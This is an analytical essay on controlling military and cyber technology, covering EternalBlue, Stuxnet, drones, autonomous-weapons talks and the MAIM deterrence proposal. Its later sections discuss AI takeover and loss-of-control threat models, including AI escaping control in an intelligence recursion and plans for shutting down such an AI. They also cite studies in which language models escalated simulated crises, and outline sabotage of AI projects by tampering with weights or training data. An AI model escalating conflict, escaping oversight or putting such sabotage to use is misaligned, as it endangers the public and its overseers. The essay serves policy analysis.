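To use an exploit, an attacker has to send it to the target. Unlike a missile, which is destroyed when it hits, the exploit arrives intact, and anyone who records the network traffic may be able to study it and build another. This may already have happened to the NSA. *Buckeye*, a report by the security company Symantec, found that a hacking group was using a version of DoublePulsar in March 2016, at least a year before the tool leaked. DoublePulsar is an NSA-linked tool that gives an attacker continued access. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before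 they leaked* (2019) connects the group to China. Symantec did not know how the group had obtained the tool, but thought the group might have rebuilt it from traffic captured during an NSA operation.

Even so, Buckeye needed considerable skill. It wrote its own program to deliver DoublePulsar and used a Windows zero-day that was not in the leaked collection. It also seems never to have had the NSA's software for managing the tools. Building a weapon from a captured attack is harder than downloading one published with everything needed to run it.

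### From the NSA to WannaCry and NotPetya

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. Nobody has publicly established who its members were or how they got the tools. On 14 March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, Microsoft issued a software patch for the vulnerability exploited by EternalBlue, one of the NSA's tools. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

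On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, a program that spread using EternalBlue, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), which examined the damage to Britain's National Health Service (NHS). It disrupted at least 34 per cent of English NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and the NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments in a week, according to the data-protection regulator, the ICO. On the evening of 12 May a security researcher stopped most of the spread by registering a web address that the program checked before running.

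NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread through the networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their data. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, and the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. If the official attributions are right, one government's exploit helped at least two others cause enormous damage within three months after the exploit was published.

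Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American armed forces and called on governments to report vulnerabilities instead of stockpiling them. Microsoft had an obvious interest in discussing the NSA's conduct, since the flaw was in its own software. The comparison understates the problem in one way, because anyone could copy EternalBlue, which isn't true of a stolen missile. It also overstates the problem, because a software patch could protect computers from EternalBlue, while the possible targets of a missile have no equivalent fix.

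### Why exploits expire

A patch can make every copy of an exploit useless at once if people install it, but not everyone has to install it to stop an outbreak. Suppose each infected computer reaches 20 others before somebody disconnects it. If half of those are unpatched, it infects ten and the outbreak grows quickly. If 4 per cent are unpatched, it infects 0.8 on average and the outbreak dies out. The threshold in this example is 5 per cent, where each infected computer infects one other on average.

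Many organisations install patches slowly, because an update may interfere with old equipment or require them to shut down a system in constant use. NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, told NHS organisations in March and April 2017 to install the patch. But the National Audit Office found that the health department had no formal way of checking whether they had followed such advice. NotPetya also collected passwords from the computers it infected and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched machine could expose a network of patched ones. Attackers were still using Buckeye's delivery program in 2018, more than a year after Microsoft had corrected one of the two vulnerabilities the program needed.

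Because exploits are perishable, a government has an option it does not have with nuclear weapons. It can disarm itself and anyone else who has found the same vulnerability by telling the manufacturer about it, but it would lose whatever intelligence the exploit was producing. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose vulnerabilities, and published its rules in November 2017. Another government could adopt a policy of disclosing everything. Disclosure does not help with a copied file of model weights, because its owner does not depend on anyone else's software staying unpatched.

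An exploit that depends on secrecy is also a poor deterrent. A state can parade its missiles, but if it shows a rival exactly how it would break into the rival's power stations, the rival can fix the vulnerability.

### Stuxnet and the cost of a serious attack

Stuxnet is the best-known evidence against the view that cyber weapons favour attackers and the weak, although the ease of copying EternalBlue supports that view. According to press reports, the United States and Israel built Stuxnet to sabotage uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The program spread through Windows computers, often on USB drives, until it reached machines connected to a particular arrangement of Siemens industrial controllers. It then changed the centrifuges' speed or internal pressure while showing the operators normal readings. Security companies discovered it in 2010.

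Lindsay, a political scientist and former naval officer, argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that Stuxnet gave a strong state a small additional advantage over a weaker one. He developed the point in *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange with Lucas Kello, who thought cyber weapons had expanded the range of harm states could do to each other short of war. Lindsay called Kello's view technological determinism. The Bush administration had reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, not counting the expertise its agencies had built up over many years. Iran had left default passwords in place and ignored known vulnerabilities. Once Stuxnet became public, security specialists around the world gave Iran free analysis and patches.

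The attackers also held back, reducing the plant's efficiency when they might have tried to wreck it. Lindsay takes this as a sign that they feared discovery. Their need for secrecy limited how much damage they could do.

In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell, explains why the costs fell this way. She accepts that complexity helps attackers in principle. If a system has 200 vulnerabilities and its defenders have a 99 per cent chance of fixing each one in time, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one remains. But an organisation can improve those odds by checking software before using it and updating it promptly, and an attacker who gets in may still be far from the goal. Those who attacked Iran's centrifuges had to know how the machines worked and how Iran's engineers ran them. Much of this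 was the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi had found so important in bomb-making, and getting it required human spies. Both sides spent more on skilled labour than on technology.

Slayton concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. Both estimates are rough, because the budgets are secret and nobody knows how fast the programme would have advanced without the attack. She also says that stopping or protecting the programme was probably worth far more to each side than it spent, so an expensive attack could still seem worthwhile. In her view, the question of whether attackers have the advantage makes sense only for a particular operation between particular opponents.

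Stuxnet's history after its discovery supports her argument. Anyone could study the code, and criminals reused one of its Windows exploits for years because it could break into ordinary computers. But nobody is known to have used the rest to destroy another country's centrifuges, since the sabotage code was useful mainly at Natanz. The hackers who cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine in December 2015 also prepared for specific targets, spending months inside the electricity companies' networks before the attack.

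NotPetya is harder to fit into this account. In 2014 Lindsay could ask where all the major cyberattacks were. Three years later, the NotPetya attackers did billions of dollars of damage with borrowed exploits. They needed to know very little about most of their victims, because office computers can be wiped in the same way everywhere. They also had little control over where the program spread, and it damaged Russian companies too. A lack of skill therefore seems to limit precise attacks on machinery much more than indiscriminate destruction. According to the notice of a talk at the Hertie School, Lindsay has since come to see Stuxnet as part of two decades of covert campaigns rather than a single act of cyber warfare.

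Slayton's argument could weaken if AI systems supplied skilled labour cheaply. In *Deception and Detection*, Maschmeyer (2025) expects AI to help defenders more, because defence relies on recognising patterns and attack relies on creative deception, which he says AI models struggle with. That judgement depends on particular models' limits, which can change quickly. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds no scholarly consensus that attackers had the advantage even before AI, although more scholars seem to lean towards that view.

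### Rules for sales and conduct

No inspector could search every computer in a country for exploits, and Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons in the dead zone. States have instead tried to regulate sales and conduct. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls on tools for "intrusion software", which evades a computer's protections to take data or change how it runs. They did so in large part because of reports that European companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. The controls covered the systems for creating, delivering and commanding intrusion software, and the technical knowledge for developing it, but not the software itself.

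Security researchers objected that a company might need a licence to tell a foreign manufacturer about a flaw in its product. The United States published a draft rule in 2015, received hundreds of mostly critical comments and withdrew it. In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted people who report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, and an American rule took effect in 2022.

The controls did give governments some power over companies. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence it had granted Hacking Team, a spyware company in Milan, after a leak of the company's files revealed many of its customers. The company then needed permission for each sale outside the European Union. But Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists though it is not a member, approved exports by NSO Group, whose spyware other governments used against journalists and dissidents. As with encryption in the 1980s, governments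 could enforce the rules against a company with an office and a sales department, and the rules' effect depended on what the company's government wanted.

The main rules on conduct are 11 voluntary norms agreed in 2015 by a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Under these norms, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime or attack the teams that respond to computer emergencies, and they should encourage people to report vulnerabilities. The attack on Ukraine's electricity companies came five months later, and the United States eventually charged Russian military officers with it. Other governments could cite the norms when they accused Russia, but the norms gave them no means of stopping it.

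A narrower agreement between the United States and China may have had more effect. In September 2015 the two countries agreed not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for their companies. The security company FireEye reported a fall in Chinese intrusions, but the fall began in 2014, before the agreement. American indictments and a reorganisation of the Chinese armed forces could explain some of the decline.

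In *The Path of Most Resistance*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Dumbacher (2025) argues that this weakness is typical of non-kinetic technologies, which do physical harm only through other equipment. She contrasts computer networks, radio and automation with aviation, spaceflight, and chemical, biological and nuclear technology, which have treaties, some with inspectors. She thinks states have managed the non-kinetic technologies with informal arrangements at best. Arms control has relied on tests, numbers or uses that outsiders can see. Leaders also feel less urgency about harm they cannot see, especially if acting on it would mean giving up a national advantage. She expects artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of what people can do, to follow the same pattern.

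The contrast is real but less sharp than she suggests. She counts autonomous weapons as kinetic, yet the only control she lists for them is a political declaration. The 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which she does not discuss, is a binding treaty that requires its members to outlaw trade in hacking tools intended for crime. Radio is the hardest case for her argument, because the International Telecommunication Union's radio regulations are also binding. Other countries can detect an offending transmitter, and every country loses if stations interfere with one another. But the union's constitution leaves its members free to run their military radio as they wish.

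## Drones, autonomous weapons and the pressure of competition

The radio treaty exempts armed forces, and many people expect any rules on AI to do the same. They argue that a state with capable rivals has to adopt military AI because its rivals will, and has to drop any rule that slows it down. Their argument applies Dafoe's mechanism, in which competition weeds out societies that reject useful technology, to one technology over a few years. Evidence that rivalry speeds up adoption would support the first claim but not necessarily the second, since a state can adopt a technology quickly and still regulate it.

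### Two centuries of adoption

*Technological Change and the International System* (Milner and Solstad, 2021) is the broadest test of the mechanism. New technology usually meets resistance at home because it threatens existing industries and jobs. In their account, a government that fears its rivals has a reason to override this resistance, which it could give in to if it felt safe. Milner and Solstad expect such fear to be more common when power is spread evenly among states, because a country is less likely to back down from a dispute with an equal.

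They measure how concentrated power was in each year with a standard index:

concentration = √[(Σs² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Here n is the number of states and s is each state's share of world resources, averaged over total population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. The index is 0 if every state has the same share and 1 if one state has everything. If there were five states, and one had 60 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, the index would be 0.5.

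The adoption data contain more than 90,000 observations of twenty technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. Each observation is the yearly change in the number of units per person. The data for each technology end when the leading country starts to abandon it, so that a country that sends fewer telegrams after getting telephones does not appear technologically backward.

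When concentration falls from 0.28 to 0.24, a typical change in the data, the expected adoption rate rises from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year. Over twenty years, a country's number of units per person would grow to about 2.3 times its starting level at the slower rate and about three times at the faster rate. Leaving out televisions and cash machines, which have little military use, makes the effect about a fifth larger. Past changes in concentration also help predict later changes in adoption, but past adoption does not help predict concentration.

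The model explains only 9 per cent of the variation in how fast a given country took up a given technology in a given year. The concentration of power alone explains about 40 per cent of the variation in the worldwide yearly average. Knowing how evenly power was spread in 1890 would help someone estimate the pace of adoption across the world, but would help very little in estimating how fast Portugal took up telephones. Dafoe would expect this, because he thinks the pattern appears only at large scale. The worldwide result is also less secure because it rests on 188 years of a single history. When Milner and Solstad allow for the spread of democracy, the estimated effect shrinks by about a third.

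Their case study is Sweden, where parliament had refused for more than a quarter of a century to pay for railways. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, the government decided on large public investment in them. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Politicians had already known for years that trains could move troops, but the war made defence seem more urgent. By the early 1870s railways took almost 15 per cent of government revenue. Rivalry evidently mattered, but Sweden had also survived for decades without a railway network.

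Milner and Solstad warn that their theory may fit cutting-edge technology and crucial military systems less well. Powerful states sometimes cooperate to keep these from spreading, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology. Frontier AI could also be an exception.

### Electricity and the industrial base

A government determined to adopt a technology may still be unable to make much use of it. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) studied how electricity affected armies and navies. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, which means that it keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and needs changes in other technologies before it has its full effect. Many people now consider AI a general-purpose technology too.

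Observers around 1900 expected electric weapons. A 1911 magazine article imagined that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores without warning. Electricity instead gave armed forces searchlights, telephones, wireless and the equipment that let a battleship direct all its heavy guns from one place. It also gave them more weapons, because electric motors made mass production easier. These changes took decades. The American navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but did not fully integrate it for another 15 years, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

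Before the First World War, the Russian armed forces paid for electrical research, trained scientists and subsidised manufacturers, but they still could not get as much electrical technology as they wanted. Russia had no leading electrical company of its own and imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, its army had hardly any working signal equipment and too little skill in encryption. The Germans could therefore read its marching orders, and they captured about 100,000 men.

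Russia's general backwardness might explain this, so Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with the submarine, which had few civilian uses. Russia's shipbuilding industry was weak too, but its submarines came much closer to Britain's, and in 1912 it launched the first submarine that could lay mines. The comparison is suggestive, though the numbers are small. British submarines sank 15 merchant vessels in the Baltic, and Russia's best class sank eight. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case.

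If AI resembles electricity, no single weapon is likely to decide which army is ahead, and a defence ministry cannot make up for a weak civilian industry by ordering more equipment. Ding and Dafoe also think people who forecast a military transformation within ten to twenty years expect it too soon, because they confuse rapid progress in a field with rapid adoption by armies. AI may well spread faster than electricity did, since a finished model does not need new wiring in every barracks, but armies would still have to train people and reorganise units, which caused much of the delay with electricity.

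### Who gains from being first

Whether a country suffers for falling behind depends partly on how quickly it can copy the leader. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) describes two possibilities. If military AI grows out of commercial products, companies in many countries will be able to imitate it, and the first army to use it will not keep its advantage for long. If the most valuable military uses have no commercial counterpart, as may be true of software that coordinates a whole battle, rivals will have to steal them or develop them independently, and the first army would gain much more.

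Ding and Dafoe object that the commercial route need not narrow the gap between armies, because an army can buy a widely available technology and still lack the engineers to use it well. Events have, however, supported the expectation that the technology would come from commercial companies. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that defence contractors have partnered with prominent AI companies to build military tools on frontier models. Armed forces that depend on such companies may have to bargain with them over what a model can be used for, as in Anthropic's dispute with the American Department of War in 2026.

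Horowitz also saw that governments could feel pressure to race whether the technology is hard or easy to copy. If it is hard, they fear never catching up, and if it is easy, they have to keep advancing just to avoid falling behind. Since the pressure exists in both cases, it must depend a good deal on what governments believe about each other. Horowitz adds that a rival's progress in AI is much harder to observe than the construction of an aircraft carrier, so governments will tend to assume the worst.

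Armed forces can still refuse a promising technology. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first valued it mainly for planes that could spot targets for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies turned it into a floating airfield. A century later, the American navy could have developed an armed, stealthy drone from the X-47B, a prototype that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. It bought a drone that refuels piloted aircraft instead. Horowitz feared that this decision might be an early sign of decline. No war has tested the decision yet, so the navy does not know how it has affected its ability to fight.

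### Drones before and after the invasion of Ukraine

Armed drones provide the best available evidence of how such weapons affect the armies that adopt or face them. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara and four colleagues argued that the effects of drones had been exaggerated. They disputed claims that drones favour the attacker, let weak armies match strong ones and end close combat. In their account, air warfare is a contest between hiding and finding. An aircraft has to stay hidden from enemy radar until it has found its target, and air defence crews have to find the aircraft without giving away their own positions. The armed drones of the time, such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, were slow and depended on radio links, so competent defenders could shoot them down or jam them.

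Calcara and his colleagues examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. In Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, Azerbaijan's drones destroyed a great deal of Armenian equipment, but Armenia relied mostly on old Soviet air defences, and an opponent with better defences might have lost far less. Azerbaijan also flew old biplanes as decoys to make the Armenian batteries reveal their positions, and its infantry still had to fight at close quarters for the town of Shusha. Many commentators nonetheless concluded that drones had won the war.

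The first year of the full-scale war in Ukraine seemed to confirm this. Ukrainian TB2s hit Russian columns in the opening weeks, but achieved much less once Russia had organised its air defences. After that, both armies turned to small drones cheap enough to lose in huge numbers. A first-person-view drone, which its pilot steers into the target using a video feed, usually costs a few hundred dollars. By 2025 both countries were reportedly making drones by the million.

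Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, estimated early that year that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. They also estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. If a drone costs $500 and four in five fail, the attacker spends $2,500 for each one that reaches its target. Even if disabling a tank worth millions takes several hits, the drones cost far less than the tank.

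The contest between hiding and finding has continued. Each side jammed the other's radio links, so engineers changed frequencies, then fitted some drones with kilometres of optical fibre, which nobody can jam. They fitted others with software that locks on to a target and completes the attack if the signal fails. Calcara and his colleagues were right that defenders would respond to each new drone, and right to doubt that drones favour the attacker, since neither army has used them to make a quick breakthrough on land. Their doubts that drones help weaker forces against stronger ones have held up less well. Ukraine had almost no warships, but it used missiles and explosive sea drones to drive the Russian fleet out of the western Black Sea.

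Ukraine is good evidence for Dafoe's mechanism in that an army fighting for its country's survival could hardly have ignored these weapons. But Ukraine's reliance on drones also had causes outside the technology. It was short of artillery shells, partly because allied governments were slow to supply them, and drones could do some of the same work. A country at peace has more time to decide what it needs, and it can study defences against drones as well as the drones themselves.

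### Does machine speed force people out?

A stronger claim is that competition will remove people from decisions to kill. According to this argument, AI lets an army find and attack targets faster, and the faster army wins. Waiting for a person to approve each attack takes too long, so an army that requires approval will lose, and every other army will see this and drop the requirement.

Horowitz agrees that AI could greatly increase the pace of fighting, even if people still make the final decision to use lethal force. But waiting for a person to decide matters far more in some tasks than in others. If a warship's radar picks up a missile skimming the sea 28 kilometres away, the missile arrives in about 90 seconds at 300 metres a second, or about 33 seconds at 850 metres a second. An officer who needs 15 seconds to approve a response uses a sixth of the available time against the slower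 missile and nearly half against the faster one. For decades, navies have had guns, such as the American Phalanx, that can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without further orders once the crew has switched them to automatic. If an attack on a supply depot takes an hour from the first sighting to the explosion, two minutes for approval is only about 3 per cent of the total.

The faster army does not always win, because it can also make mistakes faster. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which relied heavily on automation, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crews had very little time to question the system's output. Fujimoto and Benz describe a similar worry about AI advice. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises, and all five escalated, sometimes suddenly.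 Xu and colleagues (2025) got similar results with 12 newer models. Both groups tested models that companies have since replaced, in games where nothing was at stake. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would make this mistake in a real crisis, but they still give generals a reason to want time to think.

People can sometimes keep control of a weapon without approving each shot. A commander can decide beforehand what kinds of target it may attack, in which area and for how long. In Ukraine, forces have let software finish attacks mainly because jamming cuts the drone's link to its pilot, who has usually chosen the target already. Connecting the drone by fibre-optic cable also avoids the jamming, and it keeps the pilot in control until the end of the attack.

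Governments' rules also vary with the task. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the directive exempts some operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. Britain said in 2022 that it would not accept weapons that choose and attack targets without "context-appropriate" human involvement. China said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition would cover few real weapons because it included only those that, among other things, nobody could stop after launch.

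These rules leave armed forces a great deal of freedom, and a government under pressure could loosen them. But the need for speed does not alone determine what governments let machines decide, since the strictest rules apply where leaders have the least time. A president might have only minutes to respond to a warning of nuclear attack, yet in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can check that the other has kept to this, but each has its own strong reason not to let a machine start a nuclear war.

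### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed a common rule on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. In November 2026 the convention's review conference considered whether to open negotiations on a binding treaty. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed such talks, and about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report.

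News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations.

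Accounts differ on who was responsible. Khaama Press says the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, says an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. Under the consensus rule, Russia's opposition would have been enough to block a treaty, so it is unclear from the result whether the United States would have blocked one on its own.

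The competition argument predicts opposition from strong military powers. The support of more than 150 other governments is weaker evidence against the argument than it appears, because many of them have little prospect of building advanced autonomous weapons and would give up nothing. Past treaties are more informative. In 1995 the parties to the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people, before they were in general use. In 1997 a group of states went outside the convention and banned anti-personnel mines, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states later joined the mine ban, then decided in 2025 to leave because of the threat from Russia. Competition did eventually lead them to withdraw, but each had kept to the ban for more than a decade.

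A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than either of these. Vaynman and Volpe place drones among the technologies where cheating is hard to spot and inspections reveal too much. Horowitz gives the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone with a remote pilot, which would look the same from the outside if an algorithm flew it. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned one of two similar-looking Soviet missiles but not the other. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for software. States could still forbid particular uses, such as attacks on people without a human decision, but they would have to judge compliance largely from what happened in combat.

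### Does racing forbid regulation?

Politicians and companies often extend the argument about weapons to AI as a whole. They say that a country in a race cannot risk having safety rules that its rival lacks. Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and argues that it makes sense only if three premises are all true: a burst of faster development produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers down enough to matter, and being first brings more security than hasty development takes away.

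Abiri cites the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models as evidence against a lasting lead. The gap fell from 9.3 to 1.7 per cent on one popular ranking between January 2024 and February 2025. But a short lead does not necessarily favour regulation. A country eight months ahead could spend six weeks on safety testing and stay in front, but a country one month ahead would fall behind. Abiri accepts that a brief lead could justify the sacrifice if it brought a decisive advantage, so much of the argument depends on the third premise.

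Abiri's best evidence about the burden of rules is that the rival, China, has them too. Since August 2023 China has required companies to pass security assessments before they offer generative AI to the public. Baidu, one of the country's largest technology companies, reportedly had to hold back its chatbot for about six months. This refutes the claim that Chinese developers face no restraint, but it also suggests that rules can cause long delays. Once the paperwork was standard, most leading models got through within weeks. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

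Much of Abiri's other evidence comes from outside AI and is mixed. The median time for American regulators to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. This shows that a regulator with money and deadlines can work much faster, but ten months would still be a long time in AI. British financial firms that tested products in a "sandbox", under the regulator's supervision, got to market 40 per cent sooner than firms that used the ordinary procedure. But a sandbox partly exempts firms from ordinary rules, and the firms admitted may have been stronger to begin with. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57 per cent of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets rather than AI. He concedes that bad rules can be very expensive, citing American banking rules that raised the industry's costs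 by more than $50 billion a year.

Rules also differ in how much they slow AI developers. Abiri wants companies that make DNA to screen their orders, so that nobody can easily turn a model's advice into a biological weapon. Unlike a compulsory test before release, this screening takes no time away from the people who train models, so a government could require it however close the race was.

The third premise is the most important, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose two countries get 3 points each if both regulate and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each country then gains a point by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had regulated. But suppose a country that races also loses 1.5 points through accidents or criminals' misuse of its own models. Regulating is then the better choice even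 if its rival races.

Abiri believes that the harm is large enough. He fears cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation in the near term, biological weapons later, and eventually systems that nobody can control. Supporters of racing can reply that the greatest danger is a hostile government getting such systems first, which in the example would greatly lower the score of the country that regulates alone. No one has measured either danger. Abiri's phrase "mutually assured deregulation" describes a trap that both countries would be better off escaping, but this alone does not show that either can safely leave first.

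So far neither China nor the United States has acted as if competition left it no choice. China weakened its 2023 AI rules before they took effect, dropping a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accuracy. Abiri reports that scholars attribute such changes partly to competition with the United States. But China kept the security assessments and the controls on political content. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on AI regulation by individual US states. Supporters warned that without the ban the country would lose the race to China, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

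## The proposal to deter superintelligence by threat of sabotage

A country that fears losing a race can also try to sabotage the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers will do this if a rival comes close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt ran Google for ten years. Alexandr Wang was at the time head of Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers.

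*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that any state that tries to get sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and so has a reason not to try. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). The strategy also calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals and using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces, but only the deterrence part includes a claim about what the technology will lead states to do.

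### Why a rival's lead could threaten survival

The argument depends on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) defines as a superiority great enough for one actor to dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically. A lead of a few months does not normally come close to that, but Hendrycks and his co-authors think it could if AI systems took over AI research completely, a process they call an intelligence recursion. They imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at a hundred times human speed. Even if the whole field then advanced only ten times faster, it would make a decade of progress in a year. A state that began its recursion six months before its rival would make about five years of progress, at the old pace, before the rival started.

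That state could put its AI scientists to work on new weapons. It might learn to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that works, and so remove its rivals' second-strike capability, on which nuclear deterrence depends. Hendrycks and colleagues compare its likely superiority to that of the Conquistadors over the Aztecs. Other governments would have only its word that it would not use this power. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja say that American promises would not reassure Russia.

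The leader might also lose control of what it built. In a recursion, AIs would design their successors faster than anyone could check, so people would supervise very little of it. An uncontrolled AI would endanger every country, including the leader's allies. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they expect the leader to keep control.

Many experts reject one or both of these reasons. Amadori and three colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. People who hold the dominance doctrine expect the first country with superintelligence to control it and prevail over everyone else. Those who hold the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control, so of the two reasons, only the fear of a runaway AI would move them. Those who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of the work people do without upsetting the military balance, and a government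 that believed this would have little reason to attack a data centre.

### From espionage to missiles

Hendrycks and his co-authors think AI projects are easy to find and sabotage. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. Most AI companies have weak security. The supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

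A state that wanted to stop a project could begin with espionage to learn what to target, then turn to covert sabotage. A blackmailed employee might tamper with the weights or the training data, or hackers might degrade a training run so that the finished model performed worse than its developers expected. If that failed, the state could launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station, with little effort to hide the damage. The next step would be missile strikes on data centres, though the three think these would probably be unnecessary. The final escalation would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

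Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet as a model for the covert stage, but Slayton thinks Stuxnet gained little time, so the comparison is less encouraging than they suggest. Cutting off the power may also be harder than it sounds. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) mentions two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The paper is about how American authorities could shut down an AI that had escaped control, but a foreign saboteur would face the same obstacle.

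The leader could try to protect itself by burying its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and hackers and disloyal employees would remain a threat after it opened. The three conclude that "MAIM is the default". It works without a treaty because states only have to recognise the situation they are in.

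The argument combines technical claims with claims about what governments will believe or choose.

| Step in the argument | Technical part | Belief or choice |
|---|---|---|
| A recursion turns a small lead into a large one | How fast AI can improve AI without people, which nobody has measured | How far leaders trust forecasts of it |
| A large lead defeats nuclear deterrence | Whether new sensors and defences can beat submarines, decoys and mobile launchers | What the rival spends on countermeasures |
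| Rivals see the project in time | Large data centres are hard to hide | What analysts infer about the AI inside |
| Rivals can break it | Chips, cooling and power are vulnerable | How well the developer guards, spreads or buries them |
| Rivals dare to attack | Whether they have a weapon suited to a limited attack | What retaliation they expect |
| The leader holds back | Almost none | Whether it believes the threat, and expects restraint to spare it |

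To keep the regime stable, Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to tell each other which projects they would attack, build data centres far from cities, develop better cyber weapons for disabling data centres, and use AI to help with inspections. A government could do the opposite of each, which fits poorly with calling the regime the default. By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja had revised the claim. They wrote that the default was "unstructured preemption" and that their proposals would convert it into something more stable. On this account, states drift towards attacking each other's projects without any plan, but they have to build the deterrence themselves.

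### When an attack would be worth the cost

An illustrative model with invented numbers shows how much each step matters. Suppose a state gains from sabotaging a rival's project when

p × d × L > C

Here p is the chance that the sabotage succeeds, d is the chance that the project would otherwise give the rival a decisive advantage, L is the loss the state would then suffer, and C is what the state would lose by attacking, including through any retaliation.

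| Situation | p | d | L | C | Expected benefit (p × d × L) | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 10 | 15 | Yes |
| The rival disperses its chips or keeps copies of the weights elsewhere | 0.2 | 0.3 | 100 | 10 | 6 | No |
| Leaders doubt that the lead would be decisive | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 5 | No |
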